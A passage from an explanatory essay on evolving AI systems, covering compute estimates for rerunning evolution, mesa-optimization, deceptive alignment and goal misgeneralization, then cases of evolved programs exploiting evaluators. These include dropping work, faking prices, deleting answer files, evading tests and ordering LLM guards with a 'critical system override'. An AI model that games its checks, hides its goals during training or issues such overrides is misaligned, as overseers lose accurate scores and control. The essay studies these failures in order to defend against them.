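Another version of the argument replaces the third premise with the claim that if a problem was non-hard for blind evolution, it can't be extremely difficult for human engineers. This version doesn't require rerunning evolution, so it avoids the question of computing power, but it assumes that engineers are good at finding shortcuts. Shulman and Bostrom point out that anyone optimistic enough about engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

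### Counting evolution's operations

Shulman and Bostrom leave out most of life. Computers run on electricity, so engineers don't have to evolve a cell's energy supply, and the estimate can start with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago. Scoring a candidate would probably mean simulating its brain as it develops and learns, so the cost depends mainly on the number of neurons:

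- 10¹⁹ insects × 10⁵ neurons each (as in a fruit fly) = 10²⁴ neurons alive at any time
- Ten times as many to cover all other animals = 10²⁵ neurons
- 10²⁵ neurons × one billion years ≈ 3 × 10⁴¹ neuron-seconds

The total then depends on how much detail the simulation of a neuron needs.

| Type of simulation | Operations per neuron per second | Total operations |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons modelled together | 1 | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
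| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 3 × 10⁴⁴ |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | 4 × 10⁴⁷ |
| Neurons divided into many parts | 12 billion | 4 × 10⁵¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second to finish in one year. Their inputs give 10³⁴ at the lower end, so the published minimum seems to be a thousand times too low.

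Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made a similar estimate, known as the evolution anchor, as part of a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. It counts nematodes, tiny worms that vastly outnumber insects:

- Time since the first neurons: about 600 million years, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds
- Animals alive at any time: about 10²¹
- Operations per animal per second: about 10⁴ (one well-studied nematode has about 7,500 connections between neurons)

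10¹⁶ × 10²¹ × 10⁴ = 10⁴¹ operations

If each neuron performs one operation per second, Shulman and Bostrom's 10²⁵ neurons do as much computing as Cotra's nematodes, so the two estimates are closer than their choice of animals suggests. Cotra describes the inputs as rough guesses, and the nematode population alone is uncertain by a factor of a hundred.

Cotra gave a 10% probability that the evolution anchor is the best guide to the computation needed with the methods of 2020, 80% that one of five lower estimates is, and 10% that the true requirement is higher than any of them. The evolution anchor therefore served mostly as an upper limit. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, finds that using only the most plausible anchor, based on the human brain, would barely have changed the forecast. The forecast came out too late mainly because it assumed that algorithms would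 become about 30% more efficient each year, when the actual improvement was closer to 200%. (The retrospective gives the evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵ operations, which is 10,000 times Cotra's own figure.)

### Years on a real machine

In 2012, the fastest supercomputer that Shulman and Bostrom could cite was Japan's K computer, which performed 10¹⁶ operations per second. It would need 10²⁵ seconds, or about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, to perform 10⁴¹ operations.

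Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The evolution anchor, at 10⁴¹ operations, is 200 trillion times as large. If a run the size of Grok 4's takes 100 days, the same hardware would need 55 trillion years to reach the anchor, or about 4,000 times the age of the universe.

Larger runs may exist, since AI companies rarely publish these figures. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, notes that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 and are missing for about half of the models. But even a thirtyfold error would make little difference to a gap of 200 trillion.

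Epoch AI also reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the same increase would take 28 years.

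Neither rate can continue for that long without enormous improvements in energy efficiency. At a trillion operations per joule, roughly what current AI chips achieve, 10⁴¹ operations would use more energy than the world now consumes in 100 million years. The third premise is therefore false if it means repeating evolution's computation in full. It could still be true if a well-designed search needs far less computation.

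### Wasted effort and missing environments

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and much of its selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the contest between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. Bigger brains also need more energy and take longer to mature, so selection often worked against them. Cotra adds that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that survival is a very noisy measure of ability.

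An engineer could avoid much of this waste, but nobody knows how much computation that would save. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table shows the evolution anchor after each of these savings, and after a saving of 15 orders of magnitude.

| Orders of magnitude saved | Operations left | Compared with the largest known training run |
|---|---|---|
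| 0 | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times as many |
| 5 | 10³⁶ | 2 billion times as many |
| 10 | 10³¹ | 20,000 times as many |
| 15 | 10²⁶ | A fifth as many |
| 25 | 10¹⁶ | One second on the K computer |

The estimated compute ranges from completely impractical to trivial, so we can't tell from the estimate whether evolving intelligence from scratch is feasible today. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that efficiency savings would be large enough for this version of the argument to work.

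*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) points out that the estimate also leaves out the animals' environment. Evolution took place in a physical environment that already existed, but a computer would have to simulate one. If simulating each worm's surroundings took as much computation as simulating its brain, the total would double. If it took a million operations per second, the total would rise a hundredfold, to 10⁴³.

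Simulating the environment could also take less computation than simulating the brains. Programs can learn in simple games or by proving theorems, and Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. A short test may measure an animal's competence without simulating its whole life, but like the quick tests in current searches, it could reject good candidates.

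### Whether Earth was lucky

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not establish the second premise, because of an observer selection effect. Even if intelligence evolved on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, everyone who asks how likely it is to evolve would live on a planet where it had. If evolving intelligence takes that much luck, simulating the history of one planet would almost certainly fail, and the compute needed would be many times the evolution anchor.

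Philosophers disagree about how to correct for it. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the two main approaches with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

- The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) treats you as a random member of the people who exist. After heads, you were certain to be in one of these rooms, while after tails the chance was only 1%. You should therefore be 100 to 1 confident in heads.
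- The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence favours possibilities with more people. Before you learn your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Learning the number cancels this out, leaving even odds.

Under SIA, your existence is overwhelming evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because easy evolution produces far more observers. This would make the second premise almost certain. But many people find it hard to accept another implication of the same reasoning, that the universe must contain infinitely many observers like you if there is any chance that it does.

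Under SSA, your existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve, so we need other evidence, such as convergent evolution. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved complex learning and tool use separately from humans. We could have existed to observe our own evolution without these other successes, so they suggest that it is not extremely hard for clever animals to evolve from ones with simple nervous systems. They don't show how hard it was to evolve the first nervous system, which all these animals inherited, or to take the last step to human-level intelligence.

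Timing provides further evidence. Suppose that intelligence needed n "hard steps" in sequence, each of which would normally take longer than the planet remains habitable. On the rare planets where all n steps succeed within the habitable period T, the chance that they finish by time t is

(t/T)ⁿ

Intelligent life took about 4.4 billion of Earth's roughly 5.5 billion habitable years to evolve, or 80% of the time available. If it required 7 hard steps, each a lucky accident, 21% of the planets that produce intelligent life would do so this early. With 20 steps, only about 1% would, and with 100 steps practically none. A long series of lucky accidents therefore looks unlikely, but a few remain possible, and even one could be arbitrarily improbable. The physicist Brandon Carter argued that the late arrival of intelligence suggests at least some luck, because if intelligence typically took much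 less time to evolve than a planet has, most civilisations would have appeared earlier.

### Starting from existing models

AI development doesn't have to start with animals as simple as worms. Cotra observed in 2020 that machine learning had already made substantial progress on vision and movement with a tiny fraction of the computation that evolution used, and the evidence is much stronger now. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These models can write complex programs and conduct research, and that amount of compute is at least 15 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor.

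These models show that the abilities don't require as much compute as evolution used. But the models learned by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every weight, and random variation might not find the abilities as efficiently. The models also learned from text that humans wrote, and human brains are a product of evolution, the process whose compute the anchor measures.

In a more direct comparison, the evolution strategy EGGROLL used about 180 times as many GPU-hours as gradient descent to train a small language model. If the same ratio held for operations and for the largest models, evolving one of those models from scratch would take about 10²⁹ operations. That is well beyond current training runs but a trillion times less than the evolution anchor. The ratio could easily be much higher for large models, so this is only a rough illustration.

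The evolution anchor is almost irrelevant to LLM-driven evolution because the language model already contains most of the knowledge, and the search only has to find an improvement on it.

### Why selection need not produce the goal it rewards

Natural selection favours inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's success in passing on its genes, directly or through relatives. Few people have this as a goal. They want food, sex, friendship, status and happy children, and these wants tended to spread their ancestors' genes. When circumstances change, people can satisfy the same wants without spreading their genes, as they do when they use contraception. If men valued spreading their genes above everything else, they would compete to donate to sperm banks, but they don't.

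Selection acts on what an organism does, whatever its motives. Two organisms that behave identically in every situation they meet have the same fitness, even if one wants descendants and the other wants sugar. The same applies to a fitness function that scores candidates only by their behaviour.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), gives the example of an agent that learns to reach the door of a maze. If every door in training is red, the goals "go to the door" and "go to red things" produce the same score. An agent with the second goal fails only later, in a maze with a blue door and some other red object.

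Including blue doors in the tests helps, but it may not be enough. Suppose 20 of 1,000 mazes have a blue door. An agent that looks for red fails those and scores 980. Recognising doors of any colour is harder, so an agent that tries might miss the door in 30 mazes and score 970. Selection then favours the agent with the wrong goal, although the fitness function measures exactly what the designers wanted.

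The computation required may also explain why animals evolved pain instead of a desire for fitness. Hubinger and colleagues consider a baby who cares only about genetic fitness and stubs a toe. The baby would need some concept of genes and would have to work out how a damaged toe might affect its chances of having descendants. Reacting to pain takes far less thought and usually leads to the right action.

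### Mesa-optimization

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or actions for ones that do well by an objective represented inside the system. A person who compares several routes and picks the fastest is an optimizer in this sense, but a plant that turns towards the light is not, because it is only following a rule.

An optimizer can produce another optimizer. The first is called the base optimizer, and it selects according to the base objective. The one it produces is called a mesa-optimizer, and its goal is the mesa-objective. In natural history, evolution is the base optimizer, fitness is the base objective, and humans are mesa-optimizers with their own objectives.

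The circle-packing searches provide a small, harmless example. Many of the evolved programs search for good positions themselves, so they fit the definition of a mesa-optimizer, and their internal objective may differ from the evaluator's. For example, a program might maximise the sum of the radii minus 1,000 times the square of any overlap. Enlarging a circle until it overlaps its neighbour by 0.0001 would add 0.0001 to the sum and incur a penalty of only 0.00001, so the overlap raises the program's objective, but the evaluator gives the result a score of zero. The evaluator catches this mismatch immediately, and anyone can read the objective in the code, whereas in a neural network the objective may be spread over billions of weights.

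The distinction splits alignment into two problems: making the base objective capture what the designers want (outer alignment) and making the mesa-objective match the base objective (inner alignment). Forgetting the overlap check in the evaluator would be an outer alignment failure, while the agent that goes to red things has an inner alignment failure. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective in training but not everywhere.

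The most worrying case is deceptive alignment, in which a system does well in training because it expects this to protect its own objective. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this requires three things:

- The system cares about outcomes beyond the current round of training.
- It understands that a selection process is judging it, and by what standard.
- It expects the pressure to end at some point, for example when people start using it.

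A better score would then not be evidence of a better objective. The paper's argument is theoretical, and it reports no experiments. Most evolved programs don't meet the second condition because they have no concept of being tested, but a candidate that contains a capable language model might.

A system can also pursue the wrong goal without containing a clearly separate search procedure. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They still avoided obstacles skilfully but pursued the wrong goal. This is direct evidence of the general problem and doesn't depend on a comparison with biology.

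### Bostrom's objections to evolving values

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom gives three reasons for rating evolution as one of the less promising ways to give an AI human values, even though it produced creatures that have them.

A powerful search may find a design that meets the formal criteria but not the designers' intentions. The designers could avoid this by writing criteria that capture everything they care about, but that is the problem they were hoping evolution would solve. Even with perfect criteria, the problem of inner alignment would remain.

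Bostrom also warns that a search usually has to run designs to score them, including those it later rejects. A failed circle-packing program can do little damage, but a capable agent with harmful goals could do damage before the evaluator returns its score. The risk therefore depends on what the candidates can do and what they can access during testing.

Bostrom's third concern is the welfare of the candidates. Natural evolution involves vast suffering and death, and a faithful simulation might reproduce that suffering, a harm he calls "mind crime". The concern doesn't apply to evolving programs that pack circles, but it would be a serious objection to any attempt to recreate the evolution of animal brains, since the evolution anchor assumes about 10²¹ creatures alive at a time.

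### Pope's reply

The AI researcher Quintin Pope argues that natural evolution is a poor guide to how AI training works. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* and *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, both from 2023, he emphasises that human development has two levels. Evolution selects genes, which specify a learning process and some innate rewards, such as pleasure in sweet food. Each person's brain then learns from experience, and most adult values come from that learning. Gradient descent has no such intermediate step, because it directly adjusts the network that makes the decisions.

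On this view, modern people learn to like ice cream because they grow up with it, eat it and find it rewarding. They are not an example of a trained system that misbehaves in a new environment, because nobody grew up among prehistoric hunters and then moved to a modern city. The closest equivalent in AI would be rewarding a model for doing something and finding that it does it again. Pope thinks that the relation between a person's rewards and the values they learn is better evidence about AI than the relation between genetic fitness and human values.

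His second argument concerns the "sharp left turn", Nate Soares's hypothesis that an AI's abilities might suddenly extend to many new areas while its alignment fails to keep up. Humans seem to provide a precedent, since their power grew enormously within a few thousand years while their genes hardly changed. Pope attributes this growth to culture removing an unusual bottleneck. Brains learn far faster than genes evolve, but for most of history nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Once culture allowed knowledge to accumulate, humans could use much more of their ability to learn. AI training already keeps what the model learns from one step to the next, so Pope sees no similar unused ability in AI.

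In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz replied that AI systems could also gain abilities through processes faster than their original training, for example by using tools, sharing what they find or helping with AI research. The mechanism would differ from human culture, but the human case would still be some evidence that such jumps can happen. This seems right, since Pope's account weakens the precedent but leaves it some value as evidence. Neither argument gives a probability.

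Pope's ice-cream argument has a similar limit, because a system can learn the wrong goal from a single level of training, as the agents that ran past the coin did. Gradient descent, like evolution, can only respond to behaviour in the situations that training covers. Pope is still right that two levels of learning separate human behaviour from genetic fitness, and that one level of training gives designers more control.

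Others question whether evolution had a goal that humans could fail to meet. Kaj Sotala argues in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023) that evolution selected particular traits in particular environments, and that fitness only measures how strongly it did so. This usefully corrects talk of evolution "wanting" descendants. The practical problem remains, because designers do have intentions, and a high score is still weak evidence of how a candidate will behave in new conditions.

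### Where the analogy fits evolutionary search

Much of this dispute concerns gradient descent. Evolutionary search resembles natural evolution more closely, but how closely depends on what evolves.

| What evolves | What determines how a finished candidate behaves | Similarity to natural evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a network | The evolved weights | Partial: selection by score, but usually no later learning |
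| A learning rule or reward function | Later training under that rule | Closest: evolution shapes a learner |
| Code or prompts around a language model | The code and the model's earlier training | Weak: most of the behaviour predates the search |

Evolving weights leaves out the second level, so Pope's objection still applies. Evolution strategies follow a slope, as gradient descent does, so the maze problem applies equally to both. But evolution strategies receive only a total score for each candidate, while gradient descent on text receives a signal for every word. A total score can more easily reinforce unwanted behaviour that happens to accompany success.

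The closest match to natural evolution is a search that evolves how another system learns, like AutoML-Zero or the search that found Lion. These searches select a learning process by its results, as evolution selected genes by the behaviour of the brains they built. One consequence in the Lion search was that optimizers selected on small tasks sometimes did worse on large ones. The designers still chose what the trained networks had to learn, so the analogy would be much closer if the search could also change the reward.

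Singh, Lewis and Barto tested this case in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They placed a simple learning agent in a grid with food in one place and water in another, and defined its fitness as the time it spent not hungry. The agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty. They then searched for the reward function that led to the highest fitness. The best one also rewarded the agent for not being thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. With limited time to learn, the agent did better when it was rewarded for this intermediate step too.

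This is a small-scale version of the human pattern, and it suggests that a search over reward functions will tend to find proxies even when the fitness function is correct, because proxies make learning easier. Designers of such a search should expect the finished learner to value the proxy, and should test it in settings where pursuing the proxy doesn't produce the intended result, such as a grid where it can drink without ever needing to eat.

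When the evolving part is code around a language model, most of the model's tendencies come from its training. A search of a few hundred rounds can't reshape them the way natural selection reshaped brains over hundreds of millions of years. But it can select prompts and procedures that bring out tendencies the model already has, including unwanted ones that raise the score. The designers can read those prompts and procedures, unlike genes or network weights.

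## Finding designs that score well without doing the task

An exploit is a candidate that scores well without doing what the designers wanted. Repeating a noisy test usually exposes a lucky score, but an exploit tends to score just as well the second time, because the fault is in the evaluator.

### Why larger searches find more exploits

A search keeps its highest-scoring candidates, even when an error in the evaluator raised their scores. Trying more candidates also tests the evaluator on more cases, including some that its designers never considered.

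Suppose one candidate in 10,000 exploits a gap in the scoring and outscores every design that does the task. A search with 200 candidates has a 2% chance of finding such an exploit, and a search with 8,000 has a 55% chance. Exploits this rare would barely change the average score, but one would win the larger search more often than not.

The same reasoning applies to whole runs. In the transaction-scheduling experiment below, 2 of one system's 40 runs found an extreme exploit. If each run has a 5% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of k independent runs finds it is 1 − 0.95^k.

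| Independent runs | Chance that at least one finds the exploit |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 87% |

Two runs are weak evidence for the 5% figure. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6% to 17%, which would put the chance for five runs between 3% and 60%.

Language models may find gaps in a scoring rule faster than random mutation does. According to SIGOPS's *Let the Barbarians In*, a summary of Berkeley researchers' work, the first prompt includes the evaluation framework's code, so the model can read the rules it has to satisfy. NIST, the US standards agency, warns that models may also have had chances during training to learn "reward hacking" (exploiting a scoring rule).

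### Three transactions out of 300

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that belong together. Transactions that use the same data may have to wait for each other, so a good schedule puts them in an order that finishes the whole batch quickly. The scheduling task that Oved and colleagues used has three workloads of 100 transactions each, and the score is

1,000,000 / (1 + total running time)

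The evaluator checked that each schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions it contained. It did not check that the schedule contained all of them, so a program could save time by leaving some out. These are the best programs from 40 runs of each system:

| System | Score | Running time | Transactions scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvoX | 4,386 | 227 | 300 of 300 |
| OpenEvolve | 4,973 | about 200 | about 255 of 300 |
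| AdaEvolve | 21,277 | 46 | 3 of 300 |

AdaEvolve's program scheduled only one of the 100 transactions in each of three workloads, or 3 of 300 in total, and skipped the rest. Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs found this exploit, and Oved and colleagues point out that a study with one to three runs would rarely have found it.

The flaw in OpenEvolve's program would have been harder to notice. The program completed two of the workloads but dropped about 45 transactions from the third, which raised its score 13% above EvoX's. A gain of that size could easily be mistaken for the result of a better scheduling method.

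The exploit also spread once a run had found it, because programs that used it scored highly and so were likely to be chosen as parents. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* reports that in the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates reached the exploit's score. Much of that run's budget therefore went to programs that did almost none of the work.

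The follow-up study re-ran the leading programs and gave credit only to those that scheduled all 300 transactions. It dropped three runs because exploits filled the top of their archives. After this audit, the ratio of AdaEvolve's best score to that of independent sampling at equal tokens fell from 5.06 to 1.02. OpenEvolve's ratio fell from 1.14 to 1.02, and EvoX's stayed at 1.04.

The researchers checked 118 winning programs from runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, and none left out a transaction, whereas three of 120 runs with GPT-5 mini had an incomplete winner. This difference is too small to show that the Gemini model is less prone to the exploit. If the two models were equally prone, all three incomplete winners would come from GPT-5 mini runs by chance about one time in eight.

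### A false price for moving data

The same study found a different kind of exploit in Cloudcast, where programs plan how to copy data between cloud regions at low cost. Each program submitted its plan with a description of the network, including the price of each connection. The evaluator calculated the cost from the submitted prices without checking them against the real ones, so a program could deliver all the data and report a fraction of the true cost.

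Running the program again gives the same false figure. The researchers caught it only by comparing the submitted network with the original. One such program had the best score among EvoX's runs, and removing it lowered EvoX's advantage over sampling from 8% to 5%.

The table shows which faults the evaluators accepted in each of the five tasks. The middle column shows the number of runs, out of those the researchers could check, whose best program had the fault.

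| Task | Fault that the evaluator accepted | Runs affected | Largest effect on the comparison with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction scheduling | Missing transactions | 3 of 120 | 5.06 → 1.02 |
| Cloudcast | False prices | 2 of 113 | 1.08 → 1.05 |
| Cloudcast | No data delivered | 2 of 113 | Less than 0.1% |
| PRISM | Only 2% of requests served | 22 of 120 | None, because a separate check removed them |
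| 26 circles and Heilbronn triangle | None found | 0 of 120 for each | None |

PRISM had by far the most exploits, but they did no harm because the researchers required designs to serve a minimum share of requests. Without this requirement, the best of many runs would have been an exploit for all three systems. The two geometry tasks had no exploits, probably because their evaluators check the whole output, including the position of every circle or point.

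### Exploits in earlier evolutionary searches

Exploits are much older than language models. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand stories from researchers, many of them about exploits. In 1994 Karl Sims scored simulated creatures by their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to walk. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that scored well by falling over. Sims stopped this by letting each creature settle before measuring its speed.

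Fixing one flaw in a scoring rule may only lead designs to exploit another. Peter Krcah scored creatures on the height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that didn't move. He then measured the height reached by whichever block had started nearest the ground. Some creatures now scored almost ten times as well by evolving a heavy head on a long pole and flipping the foot of the pole into the air as they fell. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern in AI training, where a fix tends to lead to new exploits in areas nobody was monitoring.

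William Punch and a group of physicists searched for arrangements of carbon atoms with low energy. The search put all the atoms at the same point, much like the 26 circles stacked in one spot. The physicists corrected their energy model but ended the collaboration when the next results broke another physical law.

An exploit can also corrupt the scores of other candidates. In one project to repair faulty software, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, and the evaluator then gave every candidate a perfect score. In another case, the tests for a sorting program checked only whether its output was in order, so the evolved repair passed by always returning an empty list.

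Charles Ofria's experiment shows that programs can evolve to evade a test even when its inputs match normal conditions. He was evolving small programs that copied themselves, and wanted to remove any mutation that made them copy faster, so he tested each mutant separately and deleted those that copied faster than their parents. Copying speeds still rose, because the test inputs were always the same and programs evolved that stopped copying when they received them. Ofria then changed the inputs to match normal conditions. Programs evolved that used their speed-up at random, for example half the time, so many passed the test and copied faster afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying speed during normal operation and removing any program that copied faster than its ancestors.

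Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions. The collection shows how varied exploits are, but can't tell us how often they occur.

### Tightening AlphaEvolve's evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues found similar problems in their mathematical work with AlphaEvolve. Some arose because the evaluator checked only certain points for a condition that must hold everywhere. For example, a candidate function that is supposed to stay positive could pass the checks but dip below zero between those points.

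They tightened several evaluators to avoid such gaps:

- One task was to find a convex polygon in which every corner has four other corners at exactly the same distance from it. Crowding corners together would make the differences between distances tiny, so the researchers fixed the polygon's overall size and penalised short sides.
- Another was to arrange infinitely long cylinders so that each touches all the others. Nearly parallel cylinders could exploit rounding errors, so the evaluator required every contact to lie inside a cube with sides of length 100.
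- A third was to find the largest object that can move through a corridor with two turns. The evaluator divided the object into small cells and counted only those that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of 1.81, compared with an estimate of 1.84. The stricter figure still beat the earlier candidates, whose volumes were at most about 1.77.

If an evaluator contains a language model, candidates can also manipulate that model. In one experiment, programs had to identify a hidden function and could question a cheap model that had its formula. The model was told not to reveal the function, but it sometimes repeated the formula while answering, and the best programs became good at provoking this mistake. Georgiev and colleagues then limited the model to "yes" or "no", which stopped the leak, but many of its answers were wrong.

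In another experiment, programs questioned three guards, played by language models, to find a $110 prize. A logically perfect strategy earned only $83 on average because the models could not follow its complicated questions. A later program earned the full $110 every time by announcing a "critical system override" and ordering the guards to tell the truth, so the evaluator scored an attack on the guards above a correct solution.

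### Closing gaps before the search

Preventing an exploit is better than removing it later, since a run that has found one may produce little else. *Let the Barbarians In* (2025), the full paper from the Berkeley researchers, recommends restricting which parts of a program the language model can edit. When the researchers allowed it to rewrite whole files, exploits became more frequent and harder to spot. On PRISM, one program deleted the variable that held the memory limit, caught the resulting error and kept running without a limit. Restricted edits would have prevented that deletion. On Cloudcast, a program left out some of the data and cut its apparent cost by 90%. Restrictions also rule out some legitimate designs, so the paper suggests starting with small edits and allowing full rewrites only when the search needs more variety.

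Restricting edits can't fix a flaw in the scoring rule. In a task that involved distributing parts of a neural network, known as experts, across processors, one program balanced the load by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers had to add a rule requiring at least one copy of every expert.

Candidates should also run separately from the code and files that determine their scores. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this precaution in the training of a coding model. The system tests each submission in a fresh environment, so changes to the original environment can't carry over. Another model inspects submissions that pass, and those it classifies as exploits receive no reward. The developers also look for nearly identical submissions with different grades, which can reveal grading faults.

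*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) aims to automate the repair of evaluators, noting that earlier defences were manual and specific to one task. Designers can try a simple version of this on a new evaluator by submitting an empty answer, a partial answer and one with false data before running a search.

### Auditing the winners

The following audit combines the checks from these cases.

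| Check | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much of the task the candidate completed | Almost nothing if the evaluator records it during the run | False prices and other faults in complete answers |
| Recalculate the score from the original data | Writing a second, independent scorer | Mistakes that both scorers share |
| Run the winners again in a clean environment | About six repeat evaluations per run of 200 candidates | Exploits that work every time |
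| Test the winners on unseen inputs | Extra evaluations, and data that the search can't use | Exploits that work on any input |
| Read the code after a sudden jump in score | Expert time | Exploits that bring small gains |
| Apply the same checks to the baseline | A second audit | Faults that none of the checks detect |

Measuring completion should come first because it takes so little extra work. Storing one number per candidate would have revealed the missing transactions without any repeat evaluations. SIGOPS observes that it is often easy to check mechanically whether a load balancer still schedules all its tasks, and the transaction evaluator needed the same kind of check.

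Repeat evaluations add little compute because most candidates don't need one. The auditor goes through a run in order, keeps track of the best score that has passed so far, and re-runs a candidate only if its recorded score is higher. In the follow-up study, this took about six evaluations per run, which is roughly the number expected by chance, since 200 different scores in random order contain 5.9 new highs on average. The number rises when exploits are common, because every copy of a rejected exploit still has a higher recorded score than the best legitimate program. Identifying copies before re-running them avoids most of these extra evaluations.

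Unseen inputs are best at catching programs that have memorised the test or suit only part of it. If a program fails on a fraction f of all inputs, it passes all m random hidden tests with probability (1 − f)^m. A program that fails 1% of the time would pass 100 tests 37% of the time and 300 tests 5% of the time.

The hidden inputs also have to cover the range of cases the design is meant to handle. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for a method of tiling square grids of any size, but scored it only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. One resulting program was optimal for all of those sizes but inconsistent for others. More hidden tests on perfect squares would not have revealed this. New workloads would not have exposed the incomplete transaction schedules either, because leaving out transactions saves time on any workload.

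A sudden jump in score is a reason to read the program, but not to reject it. Robert Feldt's search for a way to brake landing aircraft found solutions that scored almost perfectly right away, because a calculation overflowed and recorded enormous forces as zero. But the jump in round 438 of the earlier circle-packing run was a real improvement. Checking for jumps also misses modest exploits such as OpenEvolve's 13% gain.

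The baseline needs the same audit because independent samples can also exploit an evaluator. Auditing only the evolved programs would make evolution look worse than it is, and auditing neither would favour whichever method found the larger exploit.

If an audit finds an exploit, the designers should repair the evaluator and rescore the archive before continuing the run. The search then also selects for passing any check they add, and later candidates may find a way around it, as Ofria's programs did and as a self-modifying agent later did with a check on its own behaviour. It therefore makes sense to keep at least one test out of the search and use it only on the finalists. Each time designers reuse that test to choose between new candidates, they select for success on it, and it becomes less useful as an independent check.

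## Selecting for the values the designers intended

An audit can catch a design that cheats, but a design that does its task properly may still neglect something the designers care about. The tutoring program described earlier could raise test marks legitimately and still tell pupils false things. To prevent this, designers have to let the neglected value affect which candidates survive, or test the winner for it before they use it.

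### Weights, constraints and several objectives

Suppose that, for each tutoring program, the evaluator measures the pupils' average mark the next day and the share of the program's answers that contain no false statement.

| Candidate | Average mark | Truthful answers | 0.7 × mark + 0.3 × truthfulness | At least 95% truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70% | 84.0 | No |
| B | 78 | 96% | 83.4 | Yes |
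| C | 60 | 99% | 71.7 | Yes |

A search that maximises the weighted sum picks A. A search with a hard constraint discards every program below 95%, then takes the highest mark among the rest, so it picks B. With these weights, one extra mark is worth 2.3 percentage points of truthfulness, so a large enough gain in marks can offset a large drop in truthfulness. The choice also depends on the weights, since B would win if marks counted for 0.65 instead of 0.7.

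Multi-objective selection avoids weights. It drops a candidate only if another is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. All three programs survive this test, and a person can choose between them at the end. It can also keep compromises that a weighted sum would miss. If B were only 80% truthful, it would lose to A or C under every weighting, although neither would beat it on both measures. But the test removes fewer candidates as measures are added. With ten unrelated measures, one candidate would beat another on all ten about once in a thousand comparisons, so more than 90 in a population of 100 would survive.

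Among the searches described so far, the best evidence that constraints work comes from the PRISM task, where a minimum share of requests kept exploits from winning.

A constraint adds little computation if the evaluator already measures the value, but the measurement must be precise. A program that is truthful 92% of the time has an 18% chance of getting at least 95 of 100 answers right. If the search produces 20 such programs, at least one will almost certainly pass a 95% threshold. With 1,000 answers per program, each program's chance of passing falls below 0.1%. A constraint also doesn't reward programs for exceeding the threshold, so winners tend to score just above it. Designers who need 95% should therefore set the threshold higher.

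### People as the fitness function

Interactive evolution suits values that people recognise but can't write down as a formula, such as the attractiveness of a design. A person looks at the candidates in each round and chooses the parents, much as Turing's experimenter would have done. In the DarwinTunes project at Imperial College London, internet volunteers rated short loops of music on a five-point scale, and the highest-rated loops became parents. The loops improved markedly for the first 500 to 600 generations and then levelled off.

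When people judge the candidates, their attention limits how large the search can be. Judging 2,500 candidates at ten seconds each takes about seven hours. A tutoring session takes longer to assess, and at ten minutes each the same search would take 417 hours, or more than ten working weeks. People also get tired, so interactive searches usually have very small populations and few rounds, which rules out most of the benefits of a large computing budget.

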